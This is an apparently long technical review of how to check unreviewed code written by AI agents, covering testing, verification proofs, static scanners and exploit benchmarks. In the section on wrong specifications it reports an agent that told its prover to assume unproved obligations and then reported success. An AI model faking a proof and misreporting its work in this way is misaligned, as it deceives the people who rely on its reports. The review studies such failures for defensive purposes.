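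The calculation also fails if the test inputs do not resemble real use. Hamlet's example is a program that processes radar signals. Real signals have a structure that random numbers almost never have, so a million random inputs might not include one that could occur in practice. Recorded signals would be better, as would old payroll files for a payroll program. But recorded inputs do not represent an attacker, who looks for inputs that make the program fail. And in a project with a new commit every minute, like Amazon's emulator, the version that passed 3,000 tests may no longer be in use.

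Rare faults are the hardest to find this way. Suppose an agent's refund code contains these lines:

```python
if order_id == 2_863_311_530:
    refund = refund * 100
```

A 32-bit order number has about 4.3 billion possible values, and only one of them triggers the fault. A million tests with random order numbers have roughly a 0.02% chance of hitting it (1,000,000 ÷ 4,294,967,296). For a 95% chance, the team would need about 13 billion tests. The 3/*n* bound still holds, since after a million passes it allows a failure rate of up to three in a million and the true rate is far lower. But a customer who knows the number can trigger the fault every time. A person reading the code would probably notice the line at once, and some fuzzers would find it by taking the number from the comparison.

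Testing the most critical software for long enough to establish its reliability is impractical, even for ordinary failures. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. One copy of such a system would run for more than 1.1 million years, on average, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for a first failure to 114 years.

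A team that already has good reason to expect reliable code can draw a stronger conclusion from a test run with no failures. *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures* (Miller, Morell and colleagues, 1992) gives formulas that combine test results with prior assumptions about the failure rate. Such assumptions are hard to justify for code that nobody has read, written by an agent whose model may have changed recently.

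Large programs need very reliable components. Dijkstra points out that if each of *N* components is correct with probability *p*, the chance that they are all correct is about *p*ᴺ. For 1,000 components that are each 99.9% likely to be correct, the chance is about 37%.

### The oracle problem

All these calculations assume an oracle, which is somebody or something that recognises a failure when it happens. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues allow for oracles that give no verdict in some cases, and compare oracles with an imaginary "ground truth" that is always right. An oracle is sound if it accepts only correct behaviour, and complete if it accepts all correct behaviour. The oracle problem is the difficulty of getting verdicts for programs whose right answers nobody knows in advance.

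Barr and colleagues group the ways to judge a program's output by the source of the verdict: a specification, something related such as an earlier version of the program, or the general knowledge that crashes and deadlocks are bad. If none is available, a person has to judge the output.

A weak oracle loosens the statistical bound. If it detects only a fraction *r* of the wrong outputs, each test reveals a failure with probability *rp* instead of *p*, so the bound becomes 3/(*rn*). With an oracle that detects half of all failures, 3,000 passes bound the failure rate at 0.2% instead of 0.1%. The fuzzer on the invoice page checked only for crashes, so *r* was zero for the leak, and no number of passes would have bounded its rate.

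Language models can produce many verdicts, but the verdicts need a basis. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) reviews 83 studies in which a model wrote an oracle or acted as one. In just over half of them, the oracle had no specification and relied instead on, for example, the model's own knowledge or the existing code. An oracle based on existing code can catch later changes to that code but not bugs already in it. If the invoice page already lets Bob open Alice's invoice, a test based on that page's code could treat this as correct.

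*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites an experiment in which generating tests from faulty code lowered the share of faults the tests detected from 25% to about 14%. An oracle should therefore be independent of the code it checks, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues. The paper adds that even an independent oracle can only compare the program with a stated requirement, and cannot determine whether the requirement is what people need.

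### Checking every input up to a bound

Testing can prove a function correct if the function has finitely many inputs and the tests cover them all, an exception to Dijkstra's remark noted in the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*. Bounded model checking makes this idea practical for some programs with far too many inputs to try one at a time.

Suppose that a Java program adds up the lines of an invoice, in cents, using 32-bit integers. The requirement is that the total of non-negative amounts is never negative. For a bound of three lines, the checker proceeds as follows:

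1. It replaces the loop with three copies of the loop's body.
2. It translates the resulting steps into a logical formula that relates the three amounts to the total.
3. It adds the opposite of the requirement, namely that the total is negative.
4. It passes the formula to a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true.

Here the solver would find a solution, such as two lines of $15 million each. Their sum is too large for a 32-bit integer, so Java wraps it to a negative number. The solution is also a failing test that anyone can run. If the solver instead proves that no solution exists, the requirement holds for every invoice of up to three lines, assuming the translation is accurate. The same method would find the faulty order number immediately, because the solver works out which value satisfies the condition instead of guessing.

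A checker with a bound of three loop passes will miss a fault that first appears on the 51st line, say at a page break. Raising the bound makes the formula larger and often much harder to solve. When a loop has a known maximum length, the checker can confirm that the bound covers every case. Someone also has to supply the oracle, such as the rule that a total must not be negative.

### Proofs that the recipient can check

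To cover inputs of any size, someone has to reason about the code in general. Dijkstra concluded in *Structured programming* that a proof of correctness should depend only on the program's text. Programmers can now write such proofs in a form that a computer checks. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, a function that finds the largest number in a list could have this specification:

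```dafny
method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
  requires |nums| > 0
  ensures result in nums
  ensures forall x :: x in nums ==> x <= result
```

The `requires` line is a precondition that the list must not be empty. The `ensures` lines are postconditions that the result is in the list and that nothing in the list is larger. Dafny turns the specification and the code into logical statements, called proof obligations, and an automatic solver tries to prove each of them for all possible inputs. If the code has a loop, its author usually has to add an invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass, such as "`result` is the largest number seen so far". Verification is possible despite Rice's theorem because the author supplies facts the verifier cannot find by itself, and because the verifier rejects any program for which it cannot complete the proof, even a correct one.

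In the 1990s, George Necula and Peter Lee realised that such proofs could also settle whom to trust. Necula and Lee, in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, describe how an operating system could safely run a program from an unknown source if the program came with a proof. Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, sets out the procedure:

1. The recipient publishes a safety policy, which states what a program may do, for example which parts of memory it may read.
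2. The producer compiles the program and attaches a proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The recipient computes a formula from the program it received. If the formula is true, the program obeys the policy.
4. The recipient checks that the attached proof really proves this formula, and then runs the program as often as it likes.

The recipient computes the formula itself, so a proof about some other program would be useless. Most tampering with the program or the proof makes the check fail, and if the check still succeeds, the altered program is safe too. The recipient has to trust the policy and a simple checker, but not the producer. How the producer found the proof doesn't matter. Finding it may have taken a great deal of work, but checking it is quick.

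An agent that writes unreviewed code is such a producer. Its model, prompts and work report do not affect whether the proof is valid.

### Proofs written by agents

Until recently, proofs took too much work for most software. Verifying the 8,700 lines of C in the seL4 operating-system kernel took about 20 person-years, according to *GenDB-V* (2026), which describes agents that build database engines and prove them correct. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes agents that wrote 1.6 million lines for the proof checker Rocq, most of them proofs about xv6, a small operating system. Nobody needs to read those proofs if Rocq accepts them and the final theorem is the right one. Most of the specifications of individual functions also need little trust, because Rocq rejects the final proof if they don't fit together.

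Agents are also doing well on benchmarks. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) verified 725 of 782 programs in a standard Dafny collection, or 92.7%. Larger projects are harder. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 43 multi-file projects with 2,705 specifications and asked them to write the code and the proofs. The best agent completed 27 projects, and there were ten that none of the agents tested completed. Those tests were in August, however, and the models have improved since.

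Philipp, who works at a German security company, provides the most detailed account of agents verifying security software. His agents wrote and verified encryption algorithms, secure connection protocols and a messaging client in SPARK. He supervised them but wrote none of their code or proofs. GNATprove proved all 49,280 proof obligations for about 78,000 lines of code, although 5,039 belong to a component that a person wrote. One encryption scheme took about six hours of supervision, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks for a comparable version. Philipp estimates that supervising agents takes 20 to 40 times less effort than verifying by hand, but he bases this on that single comparison.

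The proofs vary in strength. For a few components, such as the AES cipher, GNATprove showed that the code computes the right function. For the newer encryption schemes and most of the protocol code, it showed only the absence of run-time errors such as overflows and out-of-bounds reads. Two faults got past those weaker proofs:

- **Message encoding.** One encryption scheme comes in several sizes. The agent's code always stored two bits per number, which is right only for the smallest size. That version even passed its official test values, and only the test values for the larger sizes exposed the error.
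- **Key derivation.** The SSH standard computes each session key by hashing four values in the order *K*, *H*, *X*, session identifier. The agent swapped *H* and *X*. The opening handshake with OpenSSH, an independent program, still appeared to work, but the first encrypted packet failed.

Both programs were free of run-time errors, as GNATprove had established. Nobody had specified the order of the four values, so the code had no proof obligation to fail. Two copies of the agent's SSH program would probably have communicated without trouble, since both would have made the same mistake.

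### A correct proof of the wrong specification

A specification can be so weak that almost any program satisfies it. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, illustrate this with the task of finding the largest number. In simplified form, their example looks like this:

```dafny
method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
  ensures result >= 0
{
  result := 0;
}
```

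Dafny accepts this program because zero is not negative. The program returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7. The proof is valid for every input, and a better prover would not help, because the error is an omission in the specification.

To measure how much verification establishes, Vempaty and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 write Dafny programs for a set of simple coding tasks, using prompts from an earlier project. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those had no postcondition. For these, Dafny had established basic properties, such as that the program finishes, but not that it gives the right answer. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to a separately defined requirement. Most of the programs were correct, since 92.6% of all attempts passed the benchmark's basic tests, but the proofs added little to that evidence.

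The researchers' own system requires each proof to be linked to a separate specification, which the model also writes. On two sets of Rust tasks, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) and 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) still failed hidden tests. Bad specifications are the obvious possible cause, though errors in the translation to Rust or in the tests could also explain some failures. In the second set, 1,316 verified programs passed the hidden tests, but only 535 of them also passed further checks, including tests of whether the postcondition accepts correct outputs and rejects wrong ones.

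In Necula's scheme the recipient writes the policy, but in both of these projects the agents wrote the specifications, although a human reviewed them in Philipp's. An agent that misunderstands the task can write a wrong specification, a program that satisfies it and a valid proof that it does. An agent can also cheat, as one of Philipp's did when it could not prove some obligations, told the prover to assume them and reported success. Ye and colleagues guard against this by rejecting proofs that depend on unapproved assumptions, and their agents work from specifications that people have reviewed. The reviewers had still missed several errors, which were found because agents could submit a formal proof that a specification was impossible to satisfy or that the reference code was wrong.

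For the invoice page, someone would still have to write down that only the owner may see an invoice. That rule takes one line, which a person can read much faster than the code and its proof. The remaining reading is therefore more manageable if the specification is much shorter than the program.

A proof also depends on the software that the verified program relies on. A programmer writing on the blog kirancodes.me removed the proofs and documentation from a verified compression program and had Claude look for bugs in what was left. The verified code had no memory errors across 105 million runs, according to a passage quoted by jmason.ie (2026). Two bugs were found outside the proofs. One let an attacker make the program unavailable, which no specification had ruled out. The other was a memory error in the supporting software of Lean, the language used to write and verify the program.

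The proof checker can be faulty too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in Lean that let a bogus proof of that theorem appear as checked. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1.

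## Experiments that scan and run the same code

A scanner that flags half of the insecure programs in a collection is no better than a coin toss if it also flags half of the secure ones. An experiment therefore needs two verdicts on each program, one from the scanner and one from an independent source, such as a security test or an exploit.

Many studies only scan the code. Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, looked at nine papers on secure code generation that leading software engineering venues published in 2025. Eight of them used static analysers to evaluate the code, and four involved no manual inspection. A study that relies on a scanner alone cannot detect the weaknesses the scanner misses.

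### Flagged and unflagged programs

Lunghi and colleagues mainly studied what happens when a model sees a scanner's alerts while it writes, but they first measured how much the alerts were worth. Three open-weight models wrote Python programs without any such help. The researchers set aside programs that did not work, ran Bandit and Semgrep on the rest, and compared the alerts with a separate verdict on security. They used three collections of tasks, each with its own source for that verdict:

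- **SecEvalPlus** has 140 short tasks aimed at common weaknesses, with security tests for each task.
- **BaxBench** has web applications, which face real exploits while they run. The study used 84 of its Python tasks.
- **RiskyPy** has 73 tasks. Its makers kept a task only if Bandit or Semgrep flagged a model's solution to it. Here a language model judged whether each program had an exploitable weakness.

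On SecEvalPlus, the scanners missed nearly all of the insecure programs. Depending on which model wrote them, 62.0% to 87.3% of the working programs failed a security test, and the scanners flagged only 4.2% to 5.6% of those. For DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the most capable of the three models, they flagged nine of the 215 insecure programs. Nine of the 12 programs they flagged were insecure, but so were 206 (61%) of the 335 they didn't flag. Many of the tasks involve weaknesses that leave no pattern in the source text for a scanner's rules to match.

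The scanners raised far more alerts on BaxBench. DeepSeek-V4.1-flash produced 166 working applications there over three runs, and the published percentages correspond to these counts:

| | An exploit worked | No exploit worked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 22 | 35 | 57 |
| Not flagged | 46 | 63 | 109 |
| Total | 68 | 98 | 166 |

The scanner flagged 22 of the 68 exploitable applications (32% recall), and 22 of the 57 applications it flagged were exploitable (39% precision). Of all 166 working applications, 68 (41%) were exploitable, so picking 57 at random would have given about the same precision. Exploits worked against 42% of the unflagged applications, so a team that shipped only those would have gained nothing. With so few applications, the true difference between the exploit rates of flagged and unflagged applications could still be ten percentage points or more in either direction.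 The applications are also not fully independent, because all three runs used the same tasks.

One Semgrep rule is responsible for part of this result. It flags any server that listens on the address 0.0.0.0, meaning it accepts connections from every network the machine belongs to. BaxBench requires this setting because its tests and exploits come from outside the application's container. The most frequent alert on this benchmark was therefore for a required setting, which lowered the scanners' precision. A team would presumably switch the rule off, which might well raise precision but could only lower recall, since it would remove alerts and add none. Some of the 22 apparent successes may be coincidences, in which Semgrep flagged the address and the exploit used an unrelated flaw.

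The alerts were somewhat more informative for Qwen2.5-72B, an older model. Exploits worked against 17 of its 25 flagged applications (68%) and 24 of its 42 unflagged ones (57%). The third model produced only 12 working applications, too few to interpret.

RiskyPy ought to suit the scanners best, given how its makers chose the tasks. The scanners flagged 90 of DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's 96 insecure programs, a recall of 94%, but also 99 of its 115 secure ones. Only 22 programs had no alerts, and six of those were insecure, so the absence of an alert was some evidence of security here. The verdicts on security are also less certain than on the other benchmarks. Two experts who labelled the same 50 programs agreed on only 33, mainly because one was stricter. The language model that served as judge agreed with each expert a little under three quarters of the time.

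### Comparisons with human labels and a larger set of tests

Firouzi and Ghafari used human reviewers as the oracle. GPT-4o wrote the 1,080 Python samples, ten for each of 108 tasks, and each task targeted one type of weakness. One reviewer checked every sample for the weakness its task targeted. A second reviewer independently checked one sample per task, and the two nearly always agreed.

The reviewers considered 61% of the samples secure. Semgrep passed 60% and CodeQL passed 80%, but often not the same samples as the reviewers. Semgrep's results matched the reviewers' judgments on 65% of the samples and CodeQL's on 61%, the same rate as a tool that never raised an alert.

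| | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 54% | 52% |
| CodeQL | 34% | 67% |
| Samples flagged by both | 30% | 76% |

These alerts were more precise than random flags, which would have had a precision of 39%, the share of samples that were vulnerable. The CodeQL result is a little unclear, because its recall and precision imply agreement on about 68% of the samples instead of the reported 61%. The reviewers also looked only for the target weakness, so a sample they labelled secure may contain a different flaw.

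One of the samples that both tools passed was supposed to redirect visitors only to pages on example.com, and it checked each address against a pattern. The address `https://example.com@evil.com` may get through such a check, but a browser treats example.com as a user name and opens evil.com. A rule that looks for redirects without any check would miss this flaw, because the program does have a check, although a weak one.

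The largest comparison is by Rahman, Akil and colleagues (2026), in *SPLASH*. They ran security tests on 38,774 working programs, most of them in Python, and 14,495 failed. Four scanners, including Bandit and Semgrep, raised an alert for the relevant kind of weakness on 15% of the insecure programs and 12% of the secure ones. By these figures, roughly 43% of the flagged programs were insecure, slightly more than the 37% among all programs.

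Some tests in this study check requirements, such as a limit, that the task description never mentions. Programs that fail for this reason would make the scanners look worse than they are, but they could hardly explain why the scanners miss 85% of the insecure programs.

### Attacking only the code that passed

A team that relies on scanning ships whatever comes back clean. Pourleyli and colleagues reproduced that decision and then attacked the clean code. Their experiment had three stages:

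1. Bandit and Semgrep scanned 1,355 Python files. They flagged 701, which the researchers set aside, and raised no alert on the other 654.
2. A small language model, GPT-5.4-nano, read the 654 clean files and looked for weaknesses. It read each file five times, and a suspicion counted only if it came up in at least three readings. This produced 394 suspected weaknesses in 235 files.
3. The same model tried to exploit each suspected weakness in a container, again five times with a majority vote. It confirmed 120 weaknesses in 83 files.

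Another 20 weaknesses were partly confirmed, 208 attacks failed and 46 had no clear result. The researchers call their main measure the static-pass dynamic-fail rate:

rate = clean files with a confirmed exploit ÷ all clean files = 83 ÷ 654 ≈ 12.7%

With the partly confirmed weaknesses, the rate is 14.5%.

For this collection of files, 12.7% is more like a minimum for the share of clean files that are exploitable, provided that the confirmations are correct. The model found nothing suspicious in 419 of the clean files, so they were never attacked, and a failed attack does not prove that a file is safe. The rate also can't show whether scanning helped, because nobody attacked the 701 flagged files. The experiment therefore has no equivalent of the top row in the BaxBench table, and the clean files may or may not have been safer than the flagged ones.

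The rate would probably be lower for ordinary code. RedCode, a collection of risky scenarios for testing code agents, supplied 810 of the files and 106 of the 120 confirmations. Another 12 came from CyberNative, a set of deliberately vulnerable programs that language models wrote. Only two came from SecurityEval, a manually compiled set of programming tasks in which the model had flagged 37 possible weaknesses. Pourleyli and colleagues warn against using the overall rate to predict results for realistic tasks.

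Another concern is that one model both proposed and confirmed the weaknesses, with no human check. If the model wrongly classifies a harmless construct as dangerous, it may repeat the mistake when it judges its own exploit. The clearest case is weak random numbers, where the model flagged 29 weaknesses in two closely related categories (CWE-330 and CWE-338) and confirmed every one. Confirmation often required showing only that the program used an ordinary random-number function, which the model had already found when it read the code. The choice of function matters a great deal for a password-reset link but hardly at all for the order of songs in a playlist.

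The confirmed weaknesses also differ in how much harm they could do. The largest category, with 27 confirmations, was uncontrolled use of resources (CWE-400), such as a request that makes the program consume all its memory. These faults are among the easiest to demonstrate. The model also flagged possible code injection, which is usually more serious, in several files, but it confirmed no cases.

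### Missing rules

Some of the scanners' misses reflect gaps in their rule sets more than limits of static analysis. For five of the confirmed categories, neither tool raised an alert in any of the 1,355 files. These categories account for 42 of the 120 confirmations: 15 for weak random-number generators (CWE-338), nine for weak password hashing (CWE-916), and six for each of the other three.

Many of these gaps look easy to close. A password hash should be slow, so that an attacker who steals the database can't test billions of guesses. Someone could write a rule that flags a fast hash function applied to a variable named `password`. Bandit even raised alerts elsewhere in the collection under CWE-330, the broader category that includes weak random-number generators. But no simple pattern would find missing authorization (CWE-862), which is one of the five categories and the flaw in the invoice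 page.

In *Security of LLM-generated Code*, Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026) used CodeQL to count 12 types of weakness in Python code written by seven language models, all of them now old. CodeQL found no instances of six types, but it had no query for three of those six, so its results are not evidence that the code was free of them. Each of the other three was either absent or missed by its query, and CodeQL's output alone doesn't show which.

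A team that relies on a scanner should therefore check which weaknesses its rules cover. The check takes an afternoon and shows which faults the scanner might catch and which it will certainly miss.

### What scanning and attacking cost

The costs in Pourleyli and colleagues' experiment differ enormously:

| Stage | Amount of work | Total time | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning | 1,355 files | 77 seconds | None |
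| Looking for weaknesses | 654 files | 10.5 hours | 24.6 million |
| Trying to exploit them | 394 suspected weaknesses | 18.2 hours | 71.7 million |

Scanning took about 0.06 seconds per file, while the exploit stage took almost three minutes per suspected weakness, nearly 3,000 times as long. The total for the two stages that used the model, divided by the 83 files with a confirmed exploit, was about 21 minutes and 1.2 million tokens per file.

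A team could make the total more manageable by running many exploit attempts at once. Half of the individual attempts finished within about 25 seconds, although the slowest took more than 20 minutes. A typical code change also touches only a few files. For a project that changes as fast as Amazon's emulator, spending three minutes on each suspected flaw would still take a lot of computing, but it would be feasible if the team tried exploits only on the parts that handle outside input.

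Having a model read the code without running it costs much less. Rahman and colleagues paid $7.30 per 1,000 programs for GPT-5.6 Sol to name the vulnerable lines. They compared methods on 3,506 working programs, setting each method's threshold so that it flagged 12% of the secure ones. GPT-5.6 Sol found 21% of the insecure programs, and the scanners found 18%. The researchers' own method found 32%. It measures how much less likely a model is to copy each piece of code when asked to review it for security than when asked to review it for style. Even combined with the scanners, this method found only 37%.

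### Four checks on the same C++ programs

*The Illusion of Safety* (Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues, 2026) added a human baseline. It examined 8,918 C++ solutions to 851 programming-contest tasks. Three open-weight models (Gemma 3, LLaMA 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 Coder) wrote 7,223 of them. The other 1,695 were accepted human solutions from a dataset that predates the wide use of AI coding assistants.

The researchers applied four kinds of check. They ran each contest's public tests, if it had any. They scanned the code with two static analysers, cppcheck and clang-tidy. They repeated the tests with AddressSanitizer and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer enabled. Finally, they ran the bounded model checker ESBMC, which followed each loop for up to ten passes, with a limit of 60 seconds per program.

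| Check | Machine-written programs flagged | Human programs flagged | Adjusted odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| cppcheck | 38% | 45% | 0.68 |
| clang-tidy | 30% | 59% | Not calculated |
| Sanitisers | 9.3% | 2.6% | 2.15 |
| ESBMC | 57% | 60% | 0.75 |

The sanitiser percentages refer to programs that compiled, and the ESBMC percentages to programs on which ESBMC reached a verdict. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. An odds ratio above 1 means the check was more likely to flag machine-written code. All three ratios account for the similarity between solutions to the same task. The cppcheck ratio also adjusts for program length, and the sanitiser ratio adjusts for the share of tests a program passed.

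Machine-written code looked at least as safe as human code in the scanners' results, but its odds of a violation were about twice as high in the sanitisers' results. Integer overflow and writing past the end of a block of memory were much more common in machine-written code, while reading past the end of an array was more common in human code. Each model wrote three solutions per task, and its overall rate varied by at most 1.8 percentage points across the three sets, so sampling variation is unlikely to explain the gap.

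The scanners missed the gap largely because most of cppcheck's alerts concerned code quality, such as a value that the program stores and never uses, and longer programs received many more of these alerts. Comparing two suppliers of code by their number of alerts would therefore mostly measure differences in style and length.

### The effect of running the tests first

The sanitiser result is less alarming if a team first discards every program that fails a test. Among programs that passed all their tests, the sanitisers found violations in 14 of 764 machine-written ones (1.8%) and 27 of 748 human-written ones (3.6%). Of the 614 machine-written programs with violations, 600 had also failed an ordinary functional test.

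Mahmud and colleagues caution that the machine-written programs that passed are a small and selected group, since only 19% passed all their tests, compared with 75% of the human ones. The contests had accepted the human solutions, so the failure of a quarter of them suggests that the test set-up rejected some correct programs. There were also too few violations to show that machine-written code is safer once it passes. Still, the programs that pass are the ones that matter for unreviewed code, because few teams would knowingly ship a program that fails its tests. The study gives no evidence that machine-written programs that pass are worse than human ones that pass.

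These C++ results seem to conflict with the Python ones, where many programs that passed their functional tests were still insecure. Different inputs probably explain this. The Python studies used inputs chosen to make the programs misbehave, while the sanitisers checked the C++ programs only as they processed the contest's own test cases. The 1.8% figure therefore doesn't measure how many of the C++ programs an attacker could break.

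### Why model checking pointed the other way

ESBMC found violations slightly more often in human code, but this comparison is weak because the tool reached a verdict on only 40% of the programs, and that share was much higher for human code than for machine-written code. At first, ESBMC could not parse 56.5% of the programs, mostly because of one header file that contest programmers often include. The researchers replaced the header and made two other harmless edits, which reduced the parsing failures to 26%. Another 3,036 programs hit the time limit, using about 50 hours of computing in total.

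ESBMC also checks inputs that would never occur. One of Gemma's programs reads a number `n` and later calculates `n - 1`. ESBMC correctly reported that this overflows if `n` is −2,147,483,648, the smallest number a 32-bit integer can hold. The contest rules excluded that value, so the report was a false alarm, but the same overflow could be a real bug in a program that reads numbers from strangers on the internet.

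The opposite error occurred with a program that counts its own steps in a 32-bit variable. On three of eight tests, the program took more than two billion steps, and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer reported that the counter overflowed. ESBMC had followed the loop for ten passes and found no violation.

The sanitisers and ESBMC mostly flagged different programs. Of the 4,962 programs that ran at least one test, the sanitisers flagged 657 and ESBMC flagged 1,280, but both flagged only 120 of the same programs. Much of the difference arises because ESBMC reached no verdict on 438 of the programs that the sanitisers flagged. Where it did reach a verdict, the two methods agreed no more often than expected by chance. ESBMC reported a violation in 120 of the 219 programs with a sanitiser finding (55%) and in 1,160 of the 1,943 without one (60%).

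Mahmud and colleagues correctly conclude that no single kind of check is enough, but low overlap alone does not show that two checks complement each other, because two unreliable checks would also flag different programs. In this experiment, the sanitisers' findings are more likely to be right for the inputs they tried, because the sanitisers detected each violation as it happened. Many of ESBMC's extra findings may depend on impossible inputs, so someone would have to specify which inputs are allowed before its count could serve as an estimate of real faults.

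### Stronger analysers

All the Python experiments found many insecure programs among those the scanners had passed. In the comparisons that also covered flagged programs, an alert usually raised the probability of a flaw only modestly, and sometimes not at all. But the experiments mostly tested free pattern scanners with their standard rules. Only 11 of the 225 Semgrep rules that Lunghi and colleagues used interrupted a model while it was writing. The researchers left out CodeQL because it is too slow to run after every line, and they acknowledge that better data-flow analysis could change their results.

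The limited evidence on stronger tools is not encouraging. In Firouzi and Ghafari's comparison, CodeQL raised fewer false alarms than Semgrep but missed two thirds of the vulnerable samples. Le and colleagues found that giving a model CodeQL's alerts raised its score on hidden tests by 6.7 percentage points, while giving it feedback from attacks on the running code raised the score by 25.2 points. *Broken by Default* (2026) reports that six static tools combined missed 97.8% of the vulnerabilities that a solver had proved to exist in machine-written code. However, a vulnerability proved by a solver may not be exploitable in practice, as ESBMC's impossible inputs show.

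A fairer test of static analysis would use project-specific rules, such as one for the owner check on invoices. These experiments can't show how much such rules would help, because their tasks come from many unrelated small programs.

### Stronger agents

Most of the programs in these experiments came from models that are small or old by current standards. Rahman and colleagues also tested two stronger models on a subset of 80 tasks. Among the working programs, 6% of Claude Opus 5's and 8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's were insecure, compared with 24% to 60% for the open-weight models on the full set of tasks.

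If models wrote fewer insecure programs, a smaller share of scanner alerts would be correct, even if the scanners worked as well as before. Suppose a strong model writes 1,000 working programs, 60 of them insecure, and scanners again flag 15% of the insecure programs and 12% of the secure ones. They would flag nine insecure programs and about 113 secure ones, so only 7% of the flagged programs would be insecure. The other 51 insecure programs would ship. The actual numbers could be better or worse, because strong models may make different mistakes. If they have learned to avoid the constructs that scanners flag, the remaining flaws will mostly be ones that scanners miss.

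The low rates for strong models may not hold for agents that edit large projects, either. Le and colleagues gave agents 186 tasks in existing Python projects. Averaged over three agent programs using GPT-5.4, 69% of the changes met the benchmark's functional standard and only 20% met its security standard.

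## Benchmarks that attack the running program

The gap between function and security in Le and colleagues' results is typical of exploit benchmarks. In these benchmarks, a coding agent writes programs that researchers then run and attack. Each task follows the same steps:

1. The agent receives a specification of what the program should do. It usually leaves out security, as users often do.
2. The agent writes the code. It may build and test the program, but it can't see the benchmark's own tests.
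3. A separate machine builds the result and runs functional tests.
4. The machine runs exploit tests with prepared attacks.
5. The attempt succeeds only if it passes both sets of tests.

A benchmark needs both functional tests and exploit tests, because a program that does nothing passes every exploit test, and the insecure invoice page passed its functional tests. Bob's request for Alice's invoice was a simple exploit test of that page.

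### Results for the strongest agents

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, October 2026) reports the newest results. It covers 150 vulnerabilities in seven programming languages. Of these, 115 were publicly known, and security experts modelled the other 35 on flaws in their own companies' code. The agent faced three tasks for each vulnerability: rewriting the vulnerable functions, the whole files that contained them, or a larger part of the project, typically about 2,500 lines. GPT-5.6 Sol ran in OpenAI's agent program Codex and the other five models in Claude Code, all without internet access.

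| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Secure in all three tasks for a vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 8.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 6.7% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 2.0% |

Claude Fable 5 wrote code that passed the functional tests for 410 of the 450 tasks, but 297 of those solutions (72%) failed the security tests.

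Every task is set where programmers had already made a mistake, and Wu and colleagues favoured the harder cases, so these percentages don't estimate how much ordinary code is insecure. They also don't show that agents write worse code than people, because the original human code would score zero. By design, it passes the functional tests and fails the security tests.

In one task, the agents had to rebuild a service that imports settings from an uploaded archive. Kimi-K3 wrote 33 checks of its own, fixed a problem with corrupt archives and passed all 14 hidden functional tests. But it failed all four security tests because its code read the settings with a library's default parser, which lets an uploaded file create arbitrary objects on the server. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the same library's restricted parser and passed every test.

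Results varied widely by type of weakness. The percentages below combine all six models.

| Weakness | Typical attack | Works | Works and is secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | Send a malformed file and watch for a crash | 78% | 34% |
| Path and file handling | Try to read or write a file outside the permitted directory | 89% | 24% |
| Injection | Hide a command in ordinary data and see if it runs | 86% | 24% |
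| Deserialisation | Upload data that creates an unwanted object | 97% | 19% |
| Access control | Request another user's data or a forbidden action | 92% | 18% |
| Input validation | Send values that the program should refuse | 85% | 15% |
| Server-side request forgery | Make the server fetch something the user may not see | 90% | 2% |
| Information exposure | Look for confidential data in the program's responses | 88% | 1% |

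The agents did best where the defence is part of careful programming, such as checking that a list isn't empty before reading its first item, and worst where it depends on a policy that the specification leaves out, as it does for the invoice page. In the category closest to that example, where a user-supplied value selects a record (CWE-639), 98% of the attempts worked but only 20% were also secure.

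Another task came from LocalAI, a program for running AI models. One of its functions fetches whatever an address points to, including files on the server's disk. All six agents wrote a version that would read any file on the server, whereas the official fix allows only files in the models directory. An agent that follows such a specification has arguably done what it was asked, but few operators would want strangers to read their server's files.

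Wu and colleagues reran four of the models with one extra sentence asking for secure code without plausible vulnerabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol's share of working and secure solutions rose from 24.7% to 46.2%. Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3 gained 16 and 17 points, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only one. The functional scores changed by at most about three points. The first three models could evidently avoid many of these flaws but often didn't unless asked. Even with this reminder, more than half of the tasks remained unsolved or insecure, and the two weaknesses at the bottom of the table barely improved.

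### Short functions and newer models

The gap is smaller when the task is a single short function. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) analysed 380,800 attempts by 32 models at 119 such tasks. Among the newest flagship models, the share of attempts that worked but were insecure ranged from 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On Wu and colleagues' tasks, the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 64%. A model's rate of insecure code therefore depends on the task, so a team cannot look up one rate and apply it to its own project.

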